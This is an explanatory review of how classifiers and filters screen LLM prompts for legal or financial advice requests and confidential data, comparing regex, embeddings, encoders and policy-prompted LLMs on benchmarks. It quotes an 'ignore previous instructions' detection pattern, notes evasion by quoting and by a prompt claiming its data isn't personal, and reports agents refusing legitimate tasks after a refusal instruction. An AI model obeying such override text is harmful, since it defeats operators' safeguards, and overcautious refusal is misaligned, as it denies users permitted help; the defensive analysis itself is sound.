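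Longer patterns block fewer legitimate messages but are easier to evade. One of Cloudera's requires "ignore", then "previous", "prior" or "above", and then "instructions". Few customers will write that by chance, though one who quotes a suspected scam may still trigger it. Exempting quoted text would let that customer through, but it would also let attackers through if they added quotation marks. Inputs containing phrases like these are better sent to the slower second check that Corll recommends for ambiguous inputs. The filter can then block outright only on patterns as specific as a card number with a valid prefix and checksum.

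## How does a classifier recognise a legal or financial request?

An intent classifier scores a message as a whole, using labelled examples or a written description of the category. It can therefore recognise "Is now a good time to get into gold?" as a request for investment advice, but its classifications are estimates that an engineer can't trace to a single rule.

### Subject and intent

"What is a limited company?" and "Should I sue my landlord?" are both legal questions, but only the second seeks advice. The same distinction applies to financial questions.

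| Request | Subject | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| What is a limited company? | Law | Information |
| Should I sue my landlord? | Law | Advice |
| How do bonds pay interest? | Finance | Information |
| Should I move my savings into bonds? | Finance | Advice |

A bank may be willing to explain bonds but not to recommend one. A classifier that recognises only the subject of a request can't apply that policy, because it puts both kinds of request in the same category.

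Regulators also define investment advice by intent. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, explains that in the United States investment advice typically means a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold specific securities, based on someone's finances, goals and risk tolerance. It divides what users want into information, a strategy or a recommendation. It also acknowledges that deciding whether an exchange counts as advice is subjective and takes legal judgement, so a classifier can't be more certain than the lawyers who supply its labels.

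SurePath AI's *Understanding intent classification* describes a product that screens employees' prompts and gives each one three labels. The domain is a business area, such as Finance or Legal; the action is what the user wants done, such as Summarize or Recommend; and the topic is the subject matter, such as contracts. These labels are mainly for usage reports. Customers who want to block prompts usually define their own categories, because the built-in labels can identify legal work on a contract but not, for instance, a contract for a merger.

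### Defining the categories and labelling examples

The developer first writes a definition of the category that is precise enough for two people to label the same message the same way. For investment advice, the bank's definition might include any request to choose, time or divide up investments, but exclude questions about how a product works or what it costs.

For *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took their definitions from regulations. They used an LLM to extract prohibited behaviours from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, then grouped similar ones. Three senior financial experts separated overlapping categories, such as illegal fundraising and unauthorised investment advice, and added some that the extraction had missed. This produced 11 categories with 35 subcategories.

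The classifier then needs training examples on both sides of each boundary. Dou and colleagues rewrote every prohibited query as a permitted one with nearly the same words, so that "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Without such pairs, a classifier can do well in training by treating the word "fabricate" as proof of bad intent, and would then refuse an auditor who asked the second question.

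Even experts disagree about some labels. When three of them independently labelled the test data for *FinGuard*, their initial agreement was 86.9%. After discussion, they changed 108 labels and discarded 30 of the 1,050 examples because they couldn't settle on a label. The discarded cases were probably among the hardest, so the final test is somewhat easier than real traffic.

Few organisations have thousands of labelled requests, so many developers have an LLM write them. SurePath AI supplies a template for generating 100 varied messages that each express the intent unambiguously. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) instead generates cases close to the category's boundary. Clear examples teach a classifier what a typical request looks like, but it makes most of its mistakes on borderline ones.

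Borderline examples are also the ones an LLM is most likely to mislabel. Mazza and Levi therefore have one LLM argue for the intended label to two LLM judges, for up to two rounds. An example enters the training set only if both judges accept the label. Otherwise, the system rewrites it and tries again. In one case, a judge first labelled a chatbot's explanation of what a vaccine adjuvant is as health advice because it concerned health, then changed its verdict because the explanation recommended nothing. A model trained on about 1,000 checked examples correctly classified 85% of the human-curated test cases, compared with 58% when the examples were unchecked and 53% when a single LLM reviewed its own labels.

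### Turning text into a score

**Word counts.** The simplest classifiers ignore word order and look only at which words occur. A common weighting, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words:

weight of a word in a message = number of times it occurs × log(number of training messages / number that contain the word)

Of 10,000 training messages, 9,900 might contain "the" and 100 might contain "landlord". Each occurrence of "the" then has a weight of 0.01, and each occurrence of "landlord" has a weight of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). During training, the classifier learns how strongly each word indicates each category. WideMLP, a small neural network, has one layer of about a thousand units between the words and the categories so that it can also learn from combinations of words. fastText uses fragments of words as well as whole words, so a misspelt word still contributes to the classification.

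Such models can't distinguish "Can my bank sue my landlord?" from "Can my landlord sue my bank?" This doesn't matter if the classifier only has to recognise a legal question, but intent often depends on how the words relate to each other.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer stores the embeddings of some example messages, and the filter compares each new message with them. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

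similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the closest example is similar enough, the message gets that example's category. SurePath AI's custom categories work similarly. The method needs only a few examples and no training, but two questions about bonds will probably have similar embeddings even if only one asks for advice. A developer with more examples can train an ordinary classifier on the embeddings.

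**Fine-tuned encoders.** An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a representation without writing a reply. In fine-tuning, the developer adds a layer that outputs categories and trains the whole model on labelled examples. Dey (2026), in *ComplianceGate*, trained an encoder on 50,000 examples to sort financial-services queries by difficulty and by whether they contain personal data. It takes 7 milliseconds per query and reads only the first 128 tokens. That is enough for most queries, but a question that comes after a long story could be cut off.

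**An LLM with a written policy** can act as the classifier. The developer puts the category definitions in a prompt, adds the customer's message and asks the LLM for a label. This requires no training, and the developer can change the policy just by editing the text.

### Admit, refuse or check again

If the score were a true probability *p* that a message seeks advice, the threshold would follow from the costs of the two kinds of error. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

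p > cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs the bank nine times as much as a wrong refusal, the bank should refuse any message that scores above 0.1.

A developer can also set two thresholds, admitting requests that score below the lower one, refusing those that score above the higher one, and sending the rest to a slower check or a person. Instead of refusing a request, SurePath AI can show a warning that the user must acknowledge before continuing. If the most likely label scores under 80%, Dey's router applies its most restrictive label, which treats the query as complex and containing personal data, rather than running a second check.

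With more than two categories, one score isn't enough to describe how unsure the classifier is. Li and colleagues use two measures. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Entropy is 0.69 when the classifier assigns two categories 50% each, and 0.20 when it assigns them 95% and 5%. Li and colleagues propose sending the most uncertain tenth of conversations to human experts. These experts would not see errors that the classifier made with high confidence. In the same researchers' tests, LLMs were often highly confident in wrong verdicts on conversations where the advice was spread over several messages.

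### Requests that fit no category

A bank that accepts only questions about accounts, cards and loans can collect thousands of examples of each, but it can't collect a representative sample of everything else. If it gathers some outside requests and labels them "other", the classifier learns to reject similar requests but may not reject different kinds.

The usual output layer of a classifier makes the problem worse. It turns raw scores *z* into probabilities that must add up to 100%, using the softmax function:

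probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier for law, finance and health receives a question about football and gives the three topics low raw scores of −2, −4 and −5. Softmax only compares the scores with each other, so law gets a probability of 84%. This looks like a confident match even though law's raw score was low.

One-against-the-rest classification removes this forced choice. The developer trains a separate yes-or-no score for each category, and each raw score becomes a probability on its own:

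probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The football question now scores 12% for law, 2% for finance and 1% for health. If no category reaches the threshold, the filter rejects the message, and if several do, it picks the one with the highest score.

However, the law score is still trained only to separate law from finance and health. The training data contains no football questions, so there is no guarantee that one will score low. Whether the approach works in practice has to be measured.

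### GQR-Bench

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) introduces GQR-Bench, a test for this problem. The permitted domains are law, finance and health, with about 9,600 training queries each and 9,000 test queries in total. Queries outside these domains come from seven other datasets, which may not be used for training. Three contain toxic, offensive or hateful text in English, one contains offensive text in Danish, and one contains hateful text in Slovak. The other two contain ordinary questions, one about machine learning and the other about general knowledge.

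Accuracy on permitted queries is the share assigned to the right domain, so sending a legal question to finance counts as an error even though the filter admitted it. Accuracy on outside queries is the share rejected, averaged over the seven datasets. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

GQR-Score = 2 × permitted accuracy × outside accuracy / (permitted accuracy + outside accuracy)

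The GQR-Score is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either figure is low. A classifier that gets 99.9% of permitted queries right but rejects only 19.8% of outside ones has a GQR-Score of 33, although the ordinary average of the two figures is 60%.

| Method | Permitted queries correct | Outside queries rejected | GQR-Score | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
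| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6 | 667 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 3.6 ms |
| BGE embeddings with a trained classifier | 99.4% | 71.2% | 82.9 | 1.5 ms |
| fastText, one against the rest | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1 | 0.09 ms |
| MiniLM embedding similarity | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7 | 35 ms |
| Fine-tuned BERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.8% | 33.1 | 3.5 ms |

The two LLMs have the best overall scores, but both date from 2024 and their rank depends on the mix of outside queries. Five of the seven datasets contain abuse, whereas most off-topic messages to a bank are harmless. WideMLP, the word-count model, was better at rejecting ordinary off-topic questions. It rejected 99.2% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 90.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 93.8% of the 128 machine-learning questions, compared with 46.1% for Llama and 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini. However,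 it also wrongly rejected far more permitted queries.

BERT is an encoder from 2018 that developers still often fine-tune as a classifier. Fine-tuned BERT did almost perfectly on permitted queries, so a developer who tested only on those would have picked it, but it rejected none of the machine-learning questions. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, did no better overall. The likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusted the whole model to distinguish three domains, and no training example penalised a high score for anything else. Šléher and colleagues also passed unchanged BGE embeddings to a conventional classifier, which rejected 71% of outside queries.

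Šléher and colleagues also tried lower thresholds for WideMLP:

| WideMLP threshold | Permitted queries correct | Outside queries rejected | GQR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 82.3 |
| 0.90 | 90.9% | 80.4% | 85.3 |
| 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 |

At a threshold of 0.90, about a fifth of outside queries got through, so a score above 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the query is permitted. The developer can't apply the cost formula above to such scores until they have checked the scores against real outcomes.

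The harmonic mean also treats the two accuracies as equally important. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 messages, 900 of them permitted. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 blocks about 18 more of the 100 outside messages, but also about 83 more of the permitted ones. The GQR-Score rises by more than five points, but a bank that worries mainly about annoying customers would be better off with the lower threshold.

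The results for permitted queries are probably optimistic, because all the legal questions come from one website and all the health questions from one medical service, so a classifier can partly learn the style of each source. GQR-Bench also tests only whether a classifier recognises the subject of a query. The limited-company question and the landlord question are both legal questions, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a classifier can tell information from advice.

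### Classifiers that follow a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models for this job, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They reason about a policy that the developer supplies with each request. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a tool that screens what programmers send to coding assistants, uses the smaller model in a typical arrangement. The model receives the policy file as its system prompt and the programmer's text as the user message, then returns a decision and the categories that apply.

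As *LPG* (2026) points out, this moves the difficulty from training to reasoning. The model has to find the relevant clauses in a policy that may be long and base its verdict on them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including specialised advice. Each model had to list exactly which policy rules a conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level has about 29, including exceptions that waive other rules and conditions that tighten them. The hardest level restates policies of this kind in invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows.

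| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

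These figures overstate the problem for a filter that only has to admit or refuse requests, because a list counts as correct only if every rule on it is right. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only 52% of the time. GPT-5.5's 54% on the easiest level is therefore compatible with good judgement of single rules.

The effect of exceptions is harder to dismiss. The larger safeguard model almost never got a complete list right when it had to combine 29 interacting rules, but it did so 42% of the time when it received one rule at a time with the relevant context already arranged. Someone has to arrange that context, and the filter has to make a separate call for each rule. For the bank, this favours writing a short policy with few exceptions and asking about each rule separately.

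Many errors came from matching words instead of checking what the rule required. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. Models often applied a rule's exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A classifier could similarly mistake a customer's statement "I'm not asking you to recommend a fund" for a request for a recommendation.

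### Trained classifiers against prompted LLMs

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports this, though the trained classifier's advantage is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Dou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to detect requests for help breaking financial rules. It had an F1 of 90.2 on their test, compared with 74.3 for GPT-5.1 and 78.7 for Qwen3.5-397B, which is about fifty times its size. The best general safety classifier had 52.5, presumably because it had learned categories such as toxicity and violence. But 73% of the test requests are violations, so a filter that flagged every request would have an F1 of 84, higher than both large LLMs. The same process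 generated the test requests and the model's training data, which also gives the trained model an advantage.

Dou and colleagues then adapted their model to ten policy documents from new sources, without human-labelled training examples. F1 on queries written by experts rose from 68.4 to 93.6. All 100 of those queries were violations, so false positives were impossible and F1 depended only on recall, which rose from 52% to 88%. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the adapted model also began to refuse more legitimate questions.

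The health-advice test in *BARRED* is closer to the distinction between information and advice, although it classifies texts that may contain advice rather than requests for it. On 200 human-labelled texts, Mazza and Levi report these accuracies:

| Model | Prompted with the policy | Fine-tuned on about 1,000 synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 80% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 85% |
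| GPT-4.1 | 85% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 75% | not tested |

Fine-tuning helped both small models a great deal. The better one beat the best prompted LLM by four percentage points, or eight texts out of 200, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. Mazza and Levi work for the company Plurai, and their test included no recent prompted models.

*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) compares a fine-tuned encoder with a newer LLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on medical safety policies. The encoder was 98.9% accurate. It correctly classified 8 prompts that the LLM got wrong, and the LLM correctly classified 11 that the encoder got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The encoder took 39 milliseconds and the LLM took 569.

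This result is consistent with BERT's failure on GQR-Bench, because the medical encoder was trained to separate acceptable prompts from unacceptable ones, while BERT had no examples of what it had to reject. Fine-tuned encoders therefore suit a deny-list category such as investment advice, where the developer can collect examples of both the requests to block and the requests to allow. They are riskier for an allowlist of subjects, at least until the developer has tested them on plenty of requests outside those subjects.

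Trained classifiers are also faster. *Opir* (2026), which presents a family of general safety encoders, reports median times of 9 to 26 milliseconds for texts of 1,024 tokens, between a tenth and a thirtieth of the time taken by guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) try to keep policies editable without the delay. Their model searches a tree of policies for the ones that apply, then classifies the text under only those. In tests on agents, its permission check took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 for a fine-tuned LLM.

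### Advice that builds up over a conversation

Most of these tests use single messages, but a customer can approach investment advice gradually. Li and colleagues used LLMs to generate conversations of five or ten turns about investments. In some, the customer's questions escalate until the assistant recommends a product. In others, no single turn would count as advice, but scattered remarks about yield, risk and the customer's goals together amount to advice. An LLM judge classified each conversation by whether it contained investment advice. The table gives the judge's recall.

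| What the judge received | Escalating, 5 turns | Escalating, 10 turns | Scattered, 5 turns | Scattered, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Six random labelled examples | 95% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| The six most similar labelled examples | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

The judge missed more than half of the long conversations with scattered advice when it had only instructions. Giving it six similar examples for each conversation doubled its recall on these conversations, but required a longer prompt and a search for the examples. Li and colleagues measured only recall, so some of the gain may come from the judge flagging more conversations of every kind. An LLM also wrote the reference labels, and lawyers might have labelled some conversations differently.

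A classifier, like a regex filter, would do worse on such conversations if it checked each message separately. It needs the earlier turns, including the assistant's replies to the customer, because those replies contain part of the advice.

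## Can a classifier tell that something is confidential?

The words of a request usually show whether its subject is law or finance, but they can't reliably show whether the information is confidential, because that depends on who already has it and what they have agreed to do with it. For example, a bank's quarterly revenue is secret the day before the bank publishes its results and public the day after. A classifier that reads only the sentence "Third-quarter revenue was £412 million" gives it the same label on both days, so it is wrong on one of them.

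Trade-secret disputes depend on the same kind of facts. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) lists factors that favor one side or the other, such as whether competitors already knew the information, whether public sources contained it, and whether outsiders who received it had accepted restrictions. None of this appears in the information itself. The reviewers for *DiRAFT* (2026), a method of generating artificial financial conversations, likewise did not treat a public fact as confidential just because someone had mentioned it in a private call, and they could leave ambiguous cases labeled "uncertain".

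Suppose the bank gives its staff an assistant that sends prompts to another company's model. Four prompts show the difficulty:

- **Unreleased figure:** an employee asks for a summary that includes the £412 million, a day before the results.
- **Published figure:** a colleague sends the same text a day after the results.
- **Code name:** someone asks for a project plan for "Heron", the bank's name for a planned acquisition.
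- **Paraphrase:** a secret memo announces the closure of forty northern branches in March, and a manager asks how to tell staff that "about forty of our sites up north are going this spring".

The filter should admit only the published figure.

### What a filter can compare the prompt with

The code name is the easiest case because the bank can put it on a list. SurePath AI's *Add and use a Custom Entity classifier* recommends a regex for code names and warns that administrators often copy patterns that match only when the name is the entire prompt. A pattern for "Heron" as a separate word avoids that mistake but still misses `heron_forecast`, because the "h" is lowercase and regex treats the underscore as part of the word. It would also flag a question about the bird, so an invented word makes a better code name.

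Patterns are little help with the revenue figure. A rule for amounts in millions of pounds would flag it on both days, along with most of what a bank's finance department writes. Filtering out personal data doesn't help either, because it leaves in prices, unit costs and profit margins, which can be trade secrets but identify nobody (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*). Even a label called "secret" may mean something narrower. OpenAI (2026) tested that label in its Privacy Filter model on credentials left in program code.

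Trained models can recognise types of document. Microsoft's Purview, the data-protection product with the card-number detector described earlier, has many ready-made classifiers, including ones for legal affairs, legal agreements, financial statements, budgets and intellectual property. Most work only in English, and Microsoft tells customers not to rely on them alone for detection. Independent measurements of their precision or recall are hard to find, so a bank would have to test them on its own documents.

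A customer can also train a classifier by supplying examples that belong in a category and examples that don't. Microsoft explains that such a classifier identifies an item by what it is. Publishing an income statement doesn't change what it is, so the classifier can't tell whether it is still confidential. One of Microsoft's suggested categories, strategic business documents, includes both merger plans and press releases, which are confidential only until the bank issues them. Customers can't retrain a classifier once they have published it, so they can't add newly public documents to it as counterexamples.

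Sensitivity labels directly record whether a file is confidential. An employee marks a file "Highly Confidential", and a rule stops Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, from using its contents. But the label is attached to the file, so a paragraph copied into a prompt loses it. For typed text, the only condition Microsoft lists is "sensitive information types", which are mainly patterns and keyword lists. The trainable legal and financial classifiers are not among the conditions for Copilot, and the prompt check doesn't scan files that users upload with a prompt. A changed rule can take up to four hours to apply. If the bank publishes its results at 7 a.m. and only then lifts its block, staff may be unable to discuss the published results with Copilot until 11 a.m.

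Another approach is to compare the prompt with the company's own records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how this works:

1. The bank exports a table of sensitive values, such as customers' account numbers, names and dates of birth.
2. It converts each value into a hash, a code that reveals nothing directly about the original, and uploads only the hashes.
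3. The filter finds candidates in a text with an ordinary pattern, hashes them and looks for the same hashes in the table.
4. If it finds one, it searches the surrounding text for other values from the same row, which raise its confidence.

The table can hold 100 million rows, and the bank can refresh it daily. With a table of its own card numbers, the bank would no longer mistake a shop's order number for a card, except by rare coincidence, but it would miss cards from other banks.

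Exact matching can handle a change of status, because someone can delete a row when its contents become public. But it works badly for the revenue figure, because the main value in each row has to follow a recognisable pattern and "412" is too common to search for alone. It also misses approximations such as "just over 410 million".

Document fingerprinting applies a similar idea to longer texts. Purview turns the word pattern of a standard form, such as a blank patent application, into a hash and looks for documents with the same pattern. The operator can require an exact match, which fails if the text changes at all, or a partial match on 30% to 90% of the text. Microsoft puts the practical limit at about 100 fingerprints per customer and requires at least 256 characters of text for each. It also warns that the feature misses documents that lack some of the original form's text, so one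 paragraph pasted into a prompt will probably go undetected.

Other fingerprinting methods handle extracts better by hashing every short run of words. If the runs are five words long, a 100-word paragraph has 96 of them, and all 96 match when the paragraph is copied without the rest of the memo. Light rewording defeats this. Changing every fifth word leaves 80% of the words intact, but every run contains a changed word, so nothing matches.

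Only a comparison of meanings has much chance with the paraphrased memo. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which traces whether outside text has influenced an agent's actions, first looks for shared sequences of text and then compares embeddings. Because one sentence may only weakly resemble a long document as a whole, it also splits the document into chunks of a few sentences and takes the highest similarity:

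score = the largest of similarity(prompt, chunk 1), similarity(prompt, chunk 2), …

A bank could store embeddings of its confidential memos and score every prompt by its similarity to those memos. But a high score mostly shows that two texts share a topic. A question about a newspaper report of another bank's branch closures would also score highly, and a threshold high enough to let that question through might also let through a paraphrase of a confidential memo.

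Evidence from a related task suggests that meaning only partly survives rewording. *SemTrace* (2026) tests whether an LLM has had access to a protected document by looking for a signature in the meaning of its output. In two collections of reviews of scientific papers, it identified 100% and 98% of the reviews that carried the signature. After another model paraphrased them, it identified 68% and 92%, with no false positives. This signature is prepared in advance, so a filter comparing prompts with ordinary memos, which carry no such signature, would have less evidence of a match.

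The table gives the results to expect from how each method works. They are not measurements.

| Method | Unreleased figure | Published figure | Code name | Paraphrase of memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | Flags it, with most other amounts | Flags it wrongly | Flags it if listed | Misses it |
| Document classifier | May flag it as finance | May flag it wrongly | Usually misses it | May flag it as a business plan |
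| Exact match | Unreliable for a common number | Admits it once the row is gone | Flags it if listed | Misses it |
| Fingerprint | Flags it only inside copied text | Flags copied text until someone removes the fingerprint | Misses it alone | Misses it |
| Similarity to internal documents | Probably flags it | Probably flags it wrongly | Depends on the rest of the prompt | Best chance of flagging it |

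Wherever a method treats the two revenue prompts differently, it does so because somebody updated a record.

### Containing a secret and asking for one

All four prompts contain confidential information or once did. A prompt can also ask for confidential information without containing any. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban*, which introduced a prompt-checking product in August 2025, distinguishes between these cases. If a user gives their home address and asks for the nearest grocery shop, the product labels the prompt as personal data under "content". If they ask for somebody else's address and date of birth, it labels the prompt as personal data under "intent".

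| Content: the prompt includes | Intent: the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Personal data |
| Credentials | Malicious code |
| Source code | A way around security policies |
| Customer data | |
| Financial information | |

Personal data is the only subject for which Cloudflare's product has both a content category and an intent category. At launch, the product had no category for requests to see unreleased results or a secret memo. Its content category for financial information covers both financial numbers and confidential business data, so a published revenue figure fits the description as well as an unreleased one. Cloudflare also warns that one of the product's models, Llama 3 70B, can misclassify an address if the prompt ends with a claim that it isn't personal data. The product therefore combines several models, including Presidio for personal data.

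Prompts that contain confidential information and prompts that request it need different controls. An employee who pastes a secret into a prompt for an outside model discloses it as soon as the prompt is sent, whatever the model replies, so the check has to happen before sending. A request reveals little by itself, but it becomes dangerous when the application can fetch internal documents, and whether it should succeed depends on who is asking. Cloudflare's example policy stops engineers and marketers from requesting personal data but lets the human resources team do so, for instance to plan salaries.

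File permissions control requests for confidential information better than a classifier does. Copilot searches with the user's permissions, so Microsoft can exclude a memo the user isn't allowed to open, however they word the question. The alternative is to tell the model to keep secrets. When *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark for customer service and sales agents, added an instruction to refuse requests for sensitive information, the agents refused more of them but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

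### A layered check that did worse than a word list

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. It first checks the prompt against patterns for credentials, card numbers and similar data. A language-processing model then looks for names of customers and internal projects. Finally, the system compares the prompt with a knowledge graph, a map of the company's projects and concepts drawn from its documents. SafeGPT blocks high-risk prompts, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones and masks low-risk items. An output filter checks the LLM's replies.

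SafeGPT was tested on artificial prompts. One set, called PIIBench but unrelated to Jha's PIIBench, contains personal data in 60 of its 100 prompts. Regex alone and SafeGPT's full input check each caught 40 of the 60. Adding the output filter raised the total to 42. Removing the name-finding model or the knowledge graph from the full system changed nothing, which is unsurprising because most of the data has a fixed format.

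A second set, EnterpriseScenarios, is more relevant to business secrets because it covers healthcare, finance and proprietary information. The published rates imply that it contains 22 unsafe prompts and 28 safe ones. The last row of the table is added for comparison.

| Method | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 15 of 22 | 22 of 28 | 40.5% |
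| Regex | 15 of 22 | 14 of 28 | 51.7% |
| Keyword list | 22 of 22 | 14 of 28 | 61.1% |
| Name-finding model | 6 of 22 | 0 of 28 | 100% |
| Flagging every prompt | 22 of 22 | 28 of 28 | 44% |

SafeGPT flagged safe prompts more often than unsafe ones, and its precision was lower than that of a filter that flags everything. Desai and colleagues describe the false alarms as a deliberate preference for protecting intellectual property, but the system caught no more unsafe prompts than regex did. They trace the false alarms to the knowledge graph, which flagged proprietary terms in harmless contexts. Most of the ones they inspected involved project names or general technical terms that revealed nothing sensitive.

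The paper's introduction reports 92% precision and 87% recall, which don't match its results tables. The test is also small, so even the best result in the table, zero false alarms in 28 prompts, is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 10%. The keyword list's perfect recall may be due in large part to prompts that used the expected words. Still, these results don't support the idea that adding a semantic stage makes a filter better at recognising secrets.

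A false alarm does less harm if the system only masks a word. In one example, an employee asks for help with strategy for an unreleased project. SafeGPT replaces the project's name with a placeholder, and the model still writes a usable plan. The placeholder hides only the name, so if the prompt also describes the company that the bank wants to buy, the outside model's operator can probably work out the target. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes this criticism of word-level filters generally, and argues that people often overestimate how much sensitive information these filters remove.

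### PayPal's gateway

Sasidharan and colleagues designed the data-protection layer of PayPal's production system more narrowly, for personal and payment data rather than unreleased results or secret plans. It combines pattern rules with a specially trained detection model, which uses the surrounding words to tell a sensitive date or number from a harmless one. Both run on PayPal's own systems, so the inspection discloses nothing to an outside vendor.

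The layer runs only where an application's data classification requires it, so people decide in advance which applications handle sensitive data and whether the gateway should block, mask or replace what the detectors find. When the gateway replaces a value, it substitutes one in the same format and keeps the original for the duration of the request so that it can restore it in the reply.

The gateway never sends a prompt it couldn't finish checking, so a fault in the detector can stop the application. Blocking unchecked prompts is sensible for payment data, because an outage is temporary and the bank can't recall a number once it has sent it to a vendor.

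The engineers state that detection is probabilistic, varies in accuracy by type of data, and reduces exposure without guaranteeing that no sensitive value gets out. They present it as a supplement to data classification and vendor contracts. The gateway is good evidence that a large company can run such a design, but the published evaluation gives no detection rates, and the 4-millisecond delay the engineers measured doesn't include the detection layer.

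### What masking and surrogates do to the task

As Sasidharan and colleagues note, a model can't apply an age rule to a masked date of birth. With a surrogate date it can, but the answer may be wrong. If a rule covers customers over 65 and the surrogate date makes a 70-year-old customer appear to be 40, the model won't apply the rule. Restoring the real date in the reply doesn't correct that conclusion. A surrogate has to preserve whatever property the task depends on, which here is whether the customer is over 65.

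Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how much anonymization lowers performance. They replaced names and other identifying details with numbered labels, so that London became "location 1" wherever it appeared, and restored the originals in the answers. Across five models from 2024 and eleven benchmarks, scores typically fell by less than five percentage points on school science and common-sense questions. On questions that the model had to answer from supplied documents, as many business assistants do, the drop ranged from 22 points for the weakest model to 47 for GPT-4o mini.

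Numbered labels worked much better than a single marker for everything. If a memo mentions three subsidiaries and the filter replaces each with "[REDACTED]", the model can't tell which one made a loss. Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't help. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool, found no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases, even after accounting for the number of items removed. Both results are plausible because many prompts don't depend on who or where someone is.

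Realistic surrogates preserve the meaning of a text better than placeholders do. In tests of *SurrogateShield*, text with surrogates scored 94.85% on semantic similarity, compared with 81.59% for text with placeholders. However, high similarity does not guarantee a correct answer, and the test covered only personal data. The system sometimes chooses surrogates to suit the task. For a restaurant search, it changes the house number by two to eight so that the results are still nearby. It also keeps a separate conversation history containing only surrogates, because otherwise the application would send the real values with the user's next message.

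Business figures are harder to replace because the model calculates with them. Suppose revenue rose from £400 million to £440 million, and the filter replaces these amounts with £512 million and £391 million. The model calculates a fall of 24%. The filter then restores the two original amounts but leaves the percentage unchanged, so the employee reads that revenue fell by 24% from £400 million to £440 million.

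Multiplying both figures by the same secret number keeps the arithmetic right, since £680 million and £748 million also differ by 10%. But it reveals the growth rate, which may be the information that needs protecting. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested four such disguises on artificial companies, against an attacker who knew the method and each industry's usual prices and margins. Multiplying everything by one number exposed every profit margin in a single prompt. The other three methods revealed little at first, raising the attacker's success by at most 4.4 percentage points over guessing from industry figures.

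Companies ask about the same numbers repeatedly, though, and a new disguise each time gives the provider another independent clue. With one method, which replaces numbers with others in the same order of size, the share of margins that the attacker estimated to within five percentage points rose from 25.0% after one prompt to 59.4% after sixteen. Keeping the same disguise was safer because repeated prompts then showed the provider the same altered numbers. The share of margins the attacker recovered was 29.4 percentage points higher when the disguise changed every time.

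## Why do classifiers that score well in tests fail in use?

Most of the evidence comes from prompt-injection detectors. The same causes of failure should apply to classifiers of legal, financial or confidential content, because developers build those from the same encoders and word-count models and train them in the same way. The failure rates may be quite different.

Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained a word-count classifier to pick out restricted US diplomatic cables from a collection that WikiLeaks published. It was 99.0% accurate on the raw cables, but many of these still contained traces of their official classification, such as "(C)" for confidential at the start of a paragraph. On a sample without these traces, it was 86.3% accurate. Similarly, a classifier that a bank trained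 on its own stamped memos could learn to recognise the stamp and miss a paragraph that an employee had copied into a prompt without it.

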